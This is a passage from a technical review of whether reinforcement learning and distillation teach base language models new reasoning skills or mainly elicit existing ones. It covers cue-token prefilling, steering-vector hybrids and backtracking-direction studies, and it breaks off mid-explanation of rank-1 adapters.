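A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If each try has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, all 256 will fail about 77 per cent of the time. This matters most for long solutions. Suppose a base model gets each step right 70 per cent of the time and RL raises this to 95 per cent. The chance of completing a 40-step solution then rises from less than one in a million to about 13 per cent. The problem would look newly solvable on a pass@k curve, although the model has only become better at steps it could already do. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a similar argument and counts such solutions as new abilities, because the full solution was absent from the base model's output.

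RL can also run much longer than it did for most of the models that Yue and colleagues tested. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that prolonged RL finds strategies that the base model doesn't produce even under extensive sampling. The extra training is hard to keep stable. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a run whose score on programming contests suddenly dropped, then recovered after the researchers reset the reference model and the optimizer. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* acknowledges that ProRL's gains shrank after thousands of steps. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that standard RL learns nothing from problems that no attempt solves, which are the ones that most need new ways of reasoning.

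A model's coverage can also narrow without the model losing an ability. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the narrowing to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. On these problems, training commits the model to one kind of attempt, and if that kind is wrong, more tries won't help much.

Even if Yue and colleagues are right about coverage, most of the reasoning models' advantage still needs explaining. Their base model solved 69 per cent of the test problems in 256 tries, but picking out the correct tries required the answer key. On a single try, it scored 10 per cent and the RL-trained models scored about 25 per cent, so something in the training made correct solutions much more probable.

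### Two fixed tokens

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, suggest that a large part of this change happens in the first two tokens. They worked mainly with the base models Qwen3-14B and Olmo-3-7B. The latter comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data. If x is the prompt, c the opening of the answer and y the rest, then

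$$p(c, y \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, c)$$

A model may score badly because it seldom chooses a good opening or because it continues badly after one, and ordinary accuracy mixes the two. When Olmo-3-7B answered MATH-500 problems freely, 29 per cent of its answers began with a full stop and a blank line, and 72 per cent of those were correct. Another 56 per cent began with a full stop and a single line break, and only 25 per cent of those were correct. (The full stop completes the last sentence of the prompt.)

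This is only a correlation, so Wang and colleagues wrote the opening themselves and let the model continue, which is known as prefilling. To choose an opening, they took 30 problems from the MATH training set and found 20 openings of one or two tokens that the model was likely to produce. For each opening they sampled 16 answers per problem and measured how much the answers disagreed, using Shannon entropy:

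$$H = -\sum_a \hat p(a)\log_2 \hat p(a)$$

where p̂(a) is the share of samples that gave answer a. Sixteen identical answers give 0 bits, an even split between two answers gives 1 bit, and sixteen different answers give 4. The opening with the lowest average entropy became the model's cue.

The method doesn't use the correct answers. It relies on wrong answers being more scattered than right ones, and would fail if an opening led the model to repeat the same mistake. For Olmo-3-7B, it selected the single token for a full stop and blank line, followed by "Okay". With this cue, average entropy was 0.44 bits, compared with 1.46 without a cue. When the team later tested 500 openings against the correct answers, this one scored within 1.1 points of the best. For Qwen3-14B, the method selected "Alright" followed by a comma.

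The table shows pass@1 as a percentage. The RL models were trained without supervised fine-tuning. The Allen Institute had released the Olmo model, and Wang and colleagues trained the Qwen model with GRPO.

| Benchmark | Olmo-3-7B, no cue | with cue | after RL | Qwen3-14B, no cue | with cue | after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
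| OlympiadBench | 24.7 | 36.5 | 41.6 | 34.3 | 51.4 | 50.4 |
| AMC 23 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 46.1 | 72.1 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8 | 22.7 | 30.0 | 7.6 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| HumanEval (code) | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 86.3 | 82.6 | 88.7 |

For Qwen3-14B, the cue matches RL across the mathematics benchmarks but lowers the score on code. For Olmo-3-7B, the cue beats RL on the two easiest mathematics benchmarks but closes only about half of the gap to RL on AIME 2024 and 60 per cent of it on AIME 2025. Allowing up to 16 tries doesn't close the rest. On AIME 2024, pass@16 is 52 per cent without the cue, 57 per cent with it and 69 per cent after RL. RL therefore seems to improve Olmo on hard problems in a way that the cue doesn't.

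### Where RL changes the model

RL makes a good opening more probable, as expected if such an opening accounts for most of the gain on easier problems. When Wang and colleagues trained models with RL on the MATH training set, the probability of the cue rose from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo-3-7B and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. They then gave the base and RL models identical text and compared their next-token probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. The divergence was largest at the first two positions and stayed small afterwards.

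A swap experiment on Olmo-3-7B tested whether the opening was enough to produce the gain. One model wrote the opening, up to two tokens past the first blank line, and the other finished the answer. The base model scored 77.7 per cent on MATH-500 after an RL model's opening, compared with 75.1 for the RL model alone. The RL model scored only 43.7 per cent after a base model's opening, compared with 41.7 for the base model alone. RL had done very little to improve the continuation on these problems. Wang and colleagues also edited a single weight matrix in the base model's last layer to raise the cue's probability to 0.95, and the edited model reached similar accuracy without any RL.

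The preference for a good opening can also depend on the prompt. The team's RL-trained version of Olmo-3-32B scored 89.7 per cent on MATH-500 with the prompt used in training and 54.3 per cent with a different one. Adding a cue to the second prompt raised the score to 92.4 per cent. The model could solve the problems with either prompt, but RL had made it start well only with the one used in training.

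Small average differences later in the answer could still matter on harder problems, since a few important choices would hardly affect the average. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites several studies in which researchers replaced the base model's tokens with the RL model's at a few uncertain points and recovered most of the RL model's accuracy. This may be why a cue at the start is not enough for Olmo-3-7B on AIME.

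### Longer answers as the cause

The cue raises the average length of Olmo-3-7B's answers on MATH-500 from 4,800 tokens to 6,700, so extra computation might explain the gain. Wang and colleagues tested this by putting random tokens after the blank line instead of "Okay". The answers grew to between 7,000 and 11,500 tokens, but accuracy was only 33 to 47 per cent. Opening with "To" halved the median answer length compared with no cue and raised accuracy from 42 to 57 per cent.

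The researchers also cut off finished answers at various lengths and graded what remained. The cued answers scored higher from 1,000 tokens onwards and reached the RL model's accuracy with about half as many tokens. Without a cue, the base model needed a majority vote over nine answers, and 6.7 times as many tokens, to match one cued answer.

These controls rule out length alone as the explanation, but not the more careful version of the computation hypothesis, in which only useful intermediate steps count, because the cue also changes what the model writes. One problem asks for the size of a school where 834 music students make up two-thirds of the total. Olmo-3-7B immediately gave a wrong total, 1,002, when its response opened with "Answer", but worked through the problem in 335 tokens and reached the correct total, 1,251, when it opened with "Okay". Across MATH-500, checking phrases appeared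 in 97 per cent of answers that opened with "Okay" and 5 per cent of those that opened with "To".

### How "Okay" became a cue

The Allen Institute included synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo's mid-training, a late stage of base-model training on a selected mixture of text. Of those traces, 83 per cent begin with "Okay", a word that contains no instruction to reason. To test whether the association between "Okay" and reasoning produced the effect, Wang and colleagues changed the data and repeated part of mid-training, using 10 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. They kept the starting checkpoint, the order of the data and the random seed the same.

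In one version they replaced "okay" with "chicken" wherever it occurred. The table gives MATH-500 accuracy in per cent after a full stop, a blank line and the word shown:

| Training data | No cue | "Okay" | "Chicken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.8 | 31.9 | 2.4 |
| "Okay" renamed "chicken" | 23.3 | 38.3 | 37.2 |
| Renamed, and "Question:" labels changed to "Okay," | 26.7 | 0.2 | 40.1 |

After training on the original data, the model responded to "Chicken" with text about chicken nuggets. After the change, it wrote a comma and then a solution, but still treated a chicken as a bird in ordinary sentences. When the researchers made the same change to all 100 billion tokens, "Chicken" reached 76.9 per cent.

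The last row shows that data can also remove a cue's effect. After Wang and colleagues changed the "Question:" labels in short question-and-answer texts to "Okay,", the model responded to "Okay" by inventing a new question. They found the same pattern in another base model, SmolLM3-3B. Data can also change the effect of instructions in the prompt. After they replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the data, "Think duck duck goose" scored 17 per cent and "Think step by step" scored 15 per cent.

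How often a word opens the traces doesn't fully explain its effect. "Okay" kept its effect after the researchers removed it from mid-training, probably because it already helped at the end of the earlier training stage. "Hmm" opens only 13 of the 148,607 traces but works almost as well as "Okay". The model seems to have learned to associate these words more broadly with text in which someone thinks aloud, and "Hmm" may also be common in the middle of traces.

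### Activations after a cue

Wang and colleagues also looked for this association inside Olmo-3-7B. They recorded about 48,000 activations from layer 24 while the model processed training documents of eight kinds, including reasoning traces, mathematical exposition and web pages. For each activation from the model's own answers, they found the ten most similar activations in this collection. In the model trained on the original data, the share of these matches that came from reasoning traces was 59 per cent without a cue, 79 per cent after "Okay" and 36 per cent after "Chicken". After the renaming, the share for "Chicken" rose to 79 per cent.

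The activations therefore change along with accuracy, but their similarity may partly reflect wording, because texts that begin with "let's see" will resemble each other. Similarity also doesn't guarantee correct answers. Opening with "Problem" made the activations more like those for texts about how to plan a solution, but only 6 per cent of the answers were correct, and in one example the model listed the steps without calculating the result.

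The cue raised accuracy only when it came early. When the researchers inserted "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph, accuracy was 69 to 71 per cent, compared with 38 per cent without it. At the start of any paragraph from the third to the sixth, accuracy fell to between 23 and 30 per cent. At every position the activations at first became more like those from reasoning traces, but the change lasted through the next 128 tokens only after the two early insertions. Once an answer has taken another form, the earlier text seems to outweigh the cue.

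### Comparison with full reasoning models

Some of the traces in Olmo's mid-training data came from reasoning models such as QwQ, so this "base model" had already been through something close to distillation. The experiments show that it can reason without further training, but not that a base model learns to do so from ordinary text. Llama-3.1-8B barely improved with any cue that Wang and colleagues tried. It scored 0.5 per cent on MATH-500 without a cue and 2.0 per cent with Olmo's. When the prompt contained worked examples, it scored 18.7 per cent, and adding the cue lowered the score.

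The RL models in these comparisons are also much weaker than reasoning models trained in several stages. On MATH-500, Olmo-3-7B-Think scores 96.5 per cent and the instruction-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Instruct scores 92.1, both with a chat prompt. The base model with its cue scores 77.9, which closes two-thirds of its gap to Think but is still well below Instruct. The cue adds 1.6 points to Instruct's score, about a third of its gap to Think, and makes no difference to Think's. MATH-500 is too easy to measure the remaining gap well for models at this level, and Wang and colleagues accept that longer training pipelines may add abilities that no cue can bring out.

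In *NeuReasoner*, Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues (2026) looked for such abilities outside mathematics and code, using Qwen3 models whose reasoning mode can be switched off. At least in the larger models, a system of specialised prompts with reasoning mode off matched or beat reasoning mode on Bayesian reasoning and learning from rewards. It did worse than reasoning mode on tasks that involve risk or changing odds, such as deciding whether to keep inflating a balloon that could burst.

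## Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base model

Venhoff and colleagues intervene throughout an answer, whereas a cue acts only at the start, and they change the base model's activations instead of its text. Researchers who "diff" two related networks usually list their differences. In what the team calls constructive model diffing, they instead build the difference from parts they can name, add those parts to the base model, and measure how much of the reasoning model's accuracy this recovers. Some of the parts are mechanisms, vectors that each make the base model take one kind of reasoning step, such as a calculation. The others are heuristics, the team's term for a procedure that decides when to use which mechanism. If the rebuilt model solves nearly as many problems as the reasoning model, then training probably taught little beyond when to use each mechanism.

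The version published in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference, covers nine pairs of reasoning and base models. Four of the reasoning models are Open-Reasoner-Zero models with 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, which were trained with RL alone and are each paired with the Qwen2.5 base model of the same size. Four more are distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and their base models are Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. The last, QwQ-32B, had both kinds of training and is paired with Qwen2.5-32B. None of the pairs includes an instruction-tuned model.

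### Categories of reasoning step

The categories come from the reasoning model's traces. The researchers split the traces into sentences, averaged the activations over each sentence, and trained a very small SAE on the averages. For the October 2025 version of the paper, they used 430,122 sentences from traces on 12,102 questions in MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark covering many subjects. At most three features can be active for a sentence, and the SAE has so few features that each one works like a cluster. OpenAI's o4-mini then read up to 200 sentences from each cluster and wrote a title and description for it.

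To choose the number of categories, the team had another language model sort sentences using the descriptions, rate how well each sentence fitted its category, and judge whether pairs of categories were distinct. Scores began to level off between 10 and 20 categories. The SAEs used for the 2026 hybrids have 5 to 15 categories.

Most of the categories are mundane. Those for Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B include algebraic manipulation, arithmetic, definitions of symbols, statements of the final answer and, presumably because some of the questions were about law, legal findings. The categories are also less distinct inside the network than their titles suggest, since the SAE's directions for them were nearly parallel. The team therefore had to rely on the language model's assessment of the descriptions, which it had not checked against human judgement. Venhoff and colleagues argue that the exact list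 doesn't matter much, because their conclusion depends only on having some reasonable set of categories.

### Training a vector for each category

An SAE direction from the reasoning model may do nothing when added to the base model, so the researchers train a new vector in the base model for each category. The reasoning model first answers 9,794 questions, using up to 2,048 tokens for each. About half the questions come from the MATH training set and the rest from collections of science, theorem and general reasoning questions. The base model then reads each answer, and the researchers compare its most probable next token at each position with the token the reasoning model wrote. They keep the positions where the two differ and use the SAE to assign each one a category.

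At a position with category c, they change the base model's activation h at one layer to

$$h' = h + \alpha(h, c)\, v_c$$

where v_c is the vector for that category and α is a strength that a small network calculates from h. Training adjusts the vectors and this small network so that the reasoning model's token becomes more probable. The base model's own weights stay fixed. Suppose that after a line of algebra the base model would write "Therefore", but the reasoning model wrote "Substituting". If the SAE labels the position as algebraic manipulation, training shifts that vector so that "Substituting" becomes more likely there. The same vector has to serve every other position with the label, so it has little room to store the answers to particular problems.

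The network that sets the vectors' strength is larger than the vectors themselves. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a vector has 1,536 numbers, while the network's first layer has 1,536 × 512 weights, about 786,000. The network can only scale a fixed vector, but it can learn to reduce the vector's strength where it would do harm. The network therefore learns some of the timing from the base model's activations.

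Results varied between training runs. The team trained three sets of vectors for each pair and kept the set that did best on 788 separate questions, none from the test benchmarks.

### The hybrid at work

At each step of an answer, both models in the hybrid predict the next token from the text so far. If the predictions match, the hybrid keeps the base model's token. If they differ, the hybrid runs the SAE on the reasoning model's activation, selects the vector for the most active category, and generates the next token from the base model with that vector added. Every token in the answer comes from the base model, but the reasoning model helps determine where the base model is steered.

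In one example, the hybrid of Qwen2.5-32B and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B had to find the largest value of |a| + |b| + |c|, given that the quadratic ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The hybrid turned to a Python program, reported a maximum of 1, wrote that this looked too low, and tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1. These values meet the condition and give 17, the correct answer. The base model failed the problem without steering. The hybrid corrected itself, but it didn't show how it found the three values or prove that 17 is the maximum.

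The team measures success by the "gap recovered", the share of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model that the hybrid closes. On GSM8K, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scores 69.5 per cent, the hybrid 95.5 and the reasoning model Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B 97.2. The hybrid therefore recovers 26.0 of 27.7 points, or about 94 per cent.

### The contrast between RL and distillation

Across the benchmarks, Venhoff and colleagues report that hybrids recover roughly 76 per cent of the gap for RL-trained models and 11 per cent for distilled ones. They conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms already in the base model, while distillation adds new ones. The table shows how often the hybrids used the vectors, and for what.

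| Reasoning model | Training | Tokens steered, GSM8K (%) | Tokens steered, MATH-500 (%) | Commonest category on MATH-500 (% of steered tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B | RL | 7.1 | 5.9 | algebraic manipulation (36) |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | RL | 8.8 | 4.9 | substitution and computation (19) |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | RL | 6.9 | 5.9 | stepwise analysis (29) |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 11.5 | 12.2 | performing calculations (37) |
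| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | distillation | 15.8 | 12.0 | metacognitive self-prompts (23) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | distillation | 17.6 | 12.5 | restating the question (23) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | distillation | 15.0 | 12.9 | restating the problem (82) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | distillation | 23.3 | 23.4 | evaluating expressions (41) |
| QwQ-32B | both | 28.6 | 22.7 | arithmetic (27) |

The hybrids for distilled models steered about twice as many tokens as those for RL-trained models but gained much less from the steering. Distillation evidently moves a model further from its base. Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team found the same in *Sparse but Critical* (2026), which compares next-token probabilities before and after training. In two RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B, the probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 83 per cent of positions in one and more than 98 per cent in the other. Supervised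 fine-tuning of the same base model changed them at many more positions.

The average of 76 per cent includes weaker results on harder problems. For the 7B and 32B RL pairs, recovery is about 49 to 60 per cent on MATH-500 and on another 1,000 problems from the MATH collection. If every pair and benchmark counts equally, the other results must average more than 80 per cent. So the strongest evidence for the timing account comes from small models and school word problems, where reasoning training matters least in practice.

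The figure of 11 per cent also needs correcting. The four distilled pairs average about 8.5 per cent, and the average reaches about 10.7 only when QwQ-32B is included. Venhoff and colleagues don't explain how they count. An earlier version of their ICML abstract listed five RL-trained models and four distilled ones, while the final abstract lists four of each and one mixed, so QwQ-32B seems to have been moved from the RL group into the distillation average. From the two averages, its own recovery works out to about 20 per cent. Moving it back to the RL group would still leave a large gap, with averages of roughly 65 per cent for RL and 8.5 for distillation.

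Venhoff and colleagues cite the training of the vectors as further, independent support: the error in predicting the reasoning model's tokens fell much lower for the purely RL-trained models. But the hybrids use these same vectors, so the two results would be expected to agree. An RL-trained model's text is also closer to what its base model would write, which makes its tokens easier to predict whether or not its mechanisms were already in the base model.

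### The October 2025 version

Venhoff and colleagues first released the paper on 8 October 2025, and a workshop at the NeurIPS conference accepted it. That version drew one conclusion about reasoning models in general: a model acquires most of its reasoning mechanisms as a base model, and later training teaches it to use them at the right time. It even suggested that distillation might mainly teach timing, which the 2026 version rejects. It covered only distilled models and QwQ-32B, with these results on MATH-500 (in per cent):

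| Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2 | 68.4 | 78.6 | 17.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27.8 | 29.6 | 79.8 | 3.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.1 | 74.6 | 85.7 | 58.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.4 | 74.6 | 86.0 | 57.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 63.4 | 84.4 | 86.4 | 91 |

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the later conclusion. The hybrids for the two larger distilled models recovered more than half of the gap in 2025, but distilled models recovered an average of only 8.5 per cent in 2026. Recovery for QwQ-32B fell from 91 per cent on this benchmark to an average of about 20 per cent. The models are the same, so the change must come from the method.

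The 2025 hybrid relied on the reasoning model much more heavily. At each steered position, it tried the vector at several strengths and over several stretches of the preceding text, then kept the resulting token that the reasoning model found most probable. For the smaller models, it tried 50 combinations. When the team used a narrower range, recovery for the 14B model on MATH-500 fell from 58 to 39 per cent. With a wider range, the hybrid finds a better strength, but the reasoning model also has more tokens to pick from, and the experiment can't separate these effects. The 2026 design doesn't use this selection to train α, which depends only on the base model's activation and the category.

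The 2025 hybrid also had a general vector, trained on whole traces to capture features of style such as writing in the first person. Three ablations on the QwQ-32B pair show how much this vector contributed:

| Qwen2.5-32B with | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | Gap recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| no steering | 63.4 | 0 |
| general vector only | 76.8 | 58 |
| general vector and randomly chosen categories | 77.8 | 63 |
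| general vector and random directions | 77.2 | 60 |
| the full hybrid | 84.4 | 91 |

Venhoff and colleagues read the ablations as proof that both the learned directions and their timing matter. The ablations support this for about the last 7 points of improvement, since the right vectors at the right moments add to the general vector's effect, while neither random directions nor random categories add anything clear. But the general vector alone recovers well over half of the gap without any choice among mechanisms. Pushing the model towards the style of a reasoning trace therefore helped more than coordinating separate skills, much as a single word did in the experiments with cues.

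Few independent checks exist. Nasvytis (2025), in *Reproducibility Report for ‘Base Models Know How to Reason’*, tried to repeat the 2025 experiment on GSM8K with the smallest pair of models. By December 2025 he had trained three of the sixteen vectors and reported no results for the hybrid model. Even a finished replication would have been a poor test, because the pair's reasoning model scored 3 points below its base model.

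### The prompt and the size of the gap

The base model's prompt also changed between the versions. The 2025 prompt included an instruction to explain "step by step", and Qwen2.5-32B scored 92.6 per cent on GSM8K. The 2026 prompt contains only the question and the letter A, and the same model scores 69.5 per cent. Venhoff and colleagues chose the bare prompt so that any reasoning in the hybrid would come from the vectors and not from the instructions. This is sound for comparing the hybrid with the base model, since both get the same prompt, but the reasoning models still receive the instruction to reason step by step.

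This widens the gap unnecessarily. Going by the 2025 score of 92.6, an ordinary prompt with no vectors closes 23.1 of the 27.7 points between Qwen2.5-32B and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, or 83 per cent. That figure is approximate because other settings may also have changed between the versions. The hybrid scores 95.5, recovering 2.9 of the remaining 4.6 points, or about 63 per cent. This is close to the share recovered for the larger RL pairs on harder problems.

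Some of the gap may also come from format. Statements of the final answer account for 32 per cent of the steered tokens on GSM8K and 28 per cent on MATH-500 in the hybrid for Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B. Steering these tokens could raise the score without improving the reasoning.

### What the reasoning model passes on

A more basic objection is that the hybrid gets help from a better model. The reasoning model processes the whole answer as the hybrid writes it, and when its preferred token differs from the base model's, the difference is a hint that the base model's choice is wrong. The vectors were also trained to produce the reasoning model's tokens. The hybrid might therefore succeed because it receives the reasoning model's decisions, and not because the base model could do the work if given only the kind of step to take.

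Venhoff and colleagues answered part of this in 2025. They argued that 15 vectors can't hold enough information to dictate the right tokens for hundreds of different problems. This is true of the vectors but not of the signal that selects them. If the hybrid steers 12 per cent of tokens and uses 15 vectors equally often, the choice of where to steer and with which vector can carry up to

$$H(0.12) + 0.12 \times \log_2 15 \approx 0.53 + 0.47 = 1.0 \text{ bit per token}$$

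where H(0.12) is the entropy of a yes-or-no choice with a 12 per cent chance of yes. Over a 500-token answer that comes to 500 bits, and a whole number from 0 to 999 needs only 10. The signal almost certainly carries far less than this in practice, but counting vectors doesn't rule the objection out.

Like the token-replacement studies mentioned earlier, *Sparse but Critical* found that a few tokens from the RL-trained model can lift a base model to the RL-trained model's level. The Qwen Pilot Team also did the reverse, and found that putting a small number of the base model's choices into the RL-trained model's answers lowered accuracy to the base model's level. A hybrid that passed on the reasoning model's choices where the two models disagreed should therefore do very well, even if its categories meant nothing. However, the same study found that RL mostly shifts probability among tokens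 that were already likely under the base model. The RL-trained model may determine which tokens are chosen, but the base model could already produce most of them and continue from them. That supports the timing account for RL without requiring named mechanisms.

The objection would be much weaker if vectors worked with no reasoning model present. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*. They trained a model with RL, then froze the original and trained one vector for each of 16 layers to make it imitate the RL-trained version. The original model used the same vectors for every question and every token, without help from the RL-trained model. For Qwen3-4B, the vectors contain 40,960 numbers in total, about a hundred-thousandth of the model's size. On most tasks, they recovered over 85 per cent of the gain from RL.

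Cai and colleagues started from distilled models and Qwen3 models with reasoning mode switched off, not from base models. These models had already had a good deal of training, so RL had less to add. Still, the result makes it more plausible that the hybrids' success with RL-trained models is not just borrowed. It also changes what "timing" could mean, because a constant vector contains no information about when to do anything, so the model that receives it must already be able to determine that. RL may then have shifted a general tendency, as the general vector did in the 2025 ablations, and the elaborate procedure for choosing among categories may be unnecessary.

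### Weak vectors or new mechanisms

Distilled models pose the opposite problem because their hybrids fail. Venhoff and colleagues infer that whatever the hybrids lack is not in the base model. They acknowledge that their vectors may instead be too weak, which is plausible for several reasons.

Their method acts at one layer. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors directly with RL in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and an instruction-tuned Llama model. Vectors at all layers could match full fine-tuning. Vectors at a single layer usually helped, but none matched the full set under ordinary sampling. Using only one layer therefore limits even vectors trained with RL, so recovery measured this way is best seen as a lower bound.

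The handicap probably grows with the distance between the models. When Cai and colleagues replaced the RL-trained teacher with one trained in other ways, their vectors did much worse, and some runs collapsed. They also compared the vectors with full training and with LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the weight matrices. All three did about equally well when teacher and student were close. When they were far apart, full training did best, LoRA came next and the vectors did worst. This shows that fixed vectors fail on large differences generally, so their failure can't be a specific sign of new mechanisms. The success of full training doesn't show that the student already had the distant teacher's abilities, because full training can build new mechanisms as well as use existing ones. Venhoff and colleagues' vectors are somewhat more flexible, since their strength varies with the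 activation.

Some of the distilled hybrids also relied on very few categories of steering. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, restating the problem and adding phrases about its own thinking (labelled "metacognitive markers") account for at least 99 per cent of the steering on both GSM8K and MATH-500. Calculation hardly appears. A hybrid limited largely to these two behaviours would be a poor copy of any reasoning model.

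Another limitation is that the training answers stop at 2,048 tokens, while R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, from the same family as the distilled models here, averages around 4,000 tokens on MATH-500. The vectors are not trained on the later part of any trace that exceeds this limit, where a model is more likely to check its result or start again. The test benchmarks are also all mathematical, so the contrast between RL and distillation may not hold for code or science.

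A more powerful tool recovers much more of a distilled model's advantage. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, took Qwen2.5-Math-7B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and concentrated on the blocks that process each token separately. They started from the distilled model, put the base model's blocks back in all 28 layers, and added to each a small sparse network, the adapter, trained to make up the difference. The result wrote answers as long as the distilled model's and typically recovered 50 to 90 per cent of its gain in accuracy. Without the adapters it behaved much like the base model, even though it kept the distilled model's attention heads. (Venhoff and colleagues also cite work on rank-1 adapters, a very small change to the weights, that closed most of a similar gap.)

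The adapters contain about 229,000 learned features, so their success can't show that the base model already had the ability. But the features give some idea of what distillation changed. A language model classified 7,000 of them by the text that activates them, putting 48 per cent under general language, 37 per cent under technical content in mathematics, science and code, and only 8.6 per cent under reasoning behaviour. Hu, Ward and colleagues call this a rough measure and suggest that distillation may add more subject knowledge than reasoning mechanisms. If they are right, Venhoff and colleagues' hybrids would fall short of distilled models even with perfect vectors for every type of step, because most of the missing accuracy would come from subject knowledge.

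Their experiment on hesitation supports the same conclusion. They traced the distilled model's habit of writing "Wait" to 5,623 features. These seem to draw mainly on what the base model already represents, which fits other evidence that both models share a backtracking direction. Removing these features from the adapters shortened answers by more than half. Accuracy stayed the same on MATH-500, AMC23 and GPQA Diamond's science questions, but fell from 26 to 20 per cent on AIME 2025. In this pair of models, the most recognisable reasoning behaviour accounts for most of the extra length but, except on the hardest problems, very little of the extra accuracy.

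## What training changes in directions, weights and attention heads

The evidence for a shared backtracking direction comes from steering experiments. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) first gave 100 tasks to five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and to five baselines, at least four of them instruction-tuned, and had GPT-4o label the sentences in the answers. The distilled models averaged 27.6 sentences per answer, against 14.4 for the baselines. They used a larger share of their sentences for backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples, and about the same share for plain deduction.

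The team then looked for a direction for each behaviour. Three distilled models wrote traces for 500 tasks, and GPT-4o marked where each behaviour occurred. For a behaviour c at a given layer, the steering vector is a difference of averages:

$$v_c = \operatorname{mean}(x \text{ in passages with behaviour } c) - \operatorname{mean}(x \text{ in all text})$$

If one number in the activation averages 0.9 in backtracking passages and 0.2 overall, the vector's entry there is 0.7. The subtraction removes whatever backtracking passages share with the rest of the text. The averages include the token just before each passage, where the model may already be computing the change of course. To choose a layer, the team estimated how much adding the vector at each one would change the next-token probabilities. For backtracking, they chose layer 12 of R1-Distill-Llama-8B and layer 29 of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

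On 50 new tasks, adding a behaviour's vector made that behaviour more common, and subtracting it made the behaviour rarer. Venhoff and colleagues did not count correct answers, so the vectors' effect on accuracy is unknown. They also took every vector from a distilled model, so it is unclear whether the base models had the same directions before training.

### A direction that only the reasoning model acts on

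Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking in R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. They had the distilled model write 300 traces, ran both models over them, and computed a backtracking vector from each model's layer 10 activations. The best vectors came from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the model changed course, usually around the start of the previous sentence.

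The base model's vector and the distilled model's vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would typically score within a few hundredths of zero. Some similarity is expected, because the two networks are closely related and processed the same text. The steering results are more informative. The base model's vector made the distilled model backtrack about as much as the distilled model's vector did, but neither vector made the base model backtrack.

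Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm", so they would have missed cases where the base model corrected itself using different words. The vector barely aligns with the output directions for "wait" and similar words, so it doesn't simply make them more probable. It also had a much larger effect on backtracking than vectors for deduction or for setting up a problem. Random noise increased backtracking somewhat too, which suggests that the distilled model tends to reconsider when something disturbs its activations. The vector's direction is present in a great deal of text where no backtracking follows, and backtracking sometimes occurs without it, so it is one part of the mechanism in the one pair of models studied.

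This seems to conflict with experiments in which steering does make a base model reason, such as the hybrids. The results differ because the researchers made the vectors differently. Ward and colleagues averaged the base model's activations from shortly before a backtracking step in text it hadn't written. The average may represent something like doubt about the current approach. The distilled model's later layers respond to it by backtracking, but the base model's don't. A trained vector, by contrast, can be any direction that gets the base model's existing layers to produce the desired output, even if the model doesn't normally use that direction for anything similar. The outcomes also differ, since a base model can solve more problems without ever writing "wait".

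In this pair, distillation reused a representation but gave it a new effect. The base model had the signal but not the behaviour, so Hu and colleagues go too far in their survey when they take the result as a sign that base models inherently have certain reasoning abilities. The missing link between signal and behaviour may also help explain why the 2025 hybrid for these two models recovered so little of the gap.

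### Rank-1 adapters

If training mostly links up what is already there, a small change to the weights might be enough. The smallest change that a researcher can make to a whole weight matrix, in one sense, is to add a matrix of rank 1, which is a column of numbers multiplied by a row:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&6\\1&0&3\\-1&0&-3\end{pmatrix}$$

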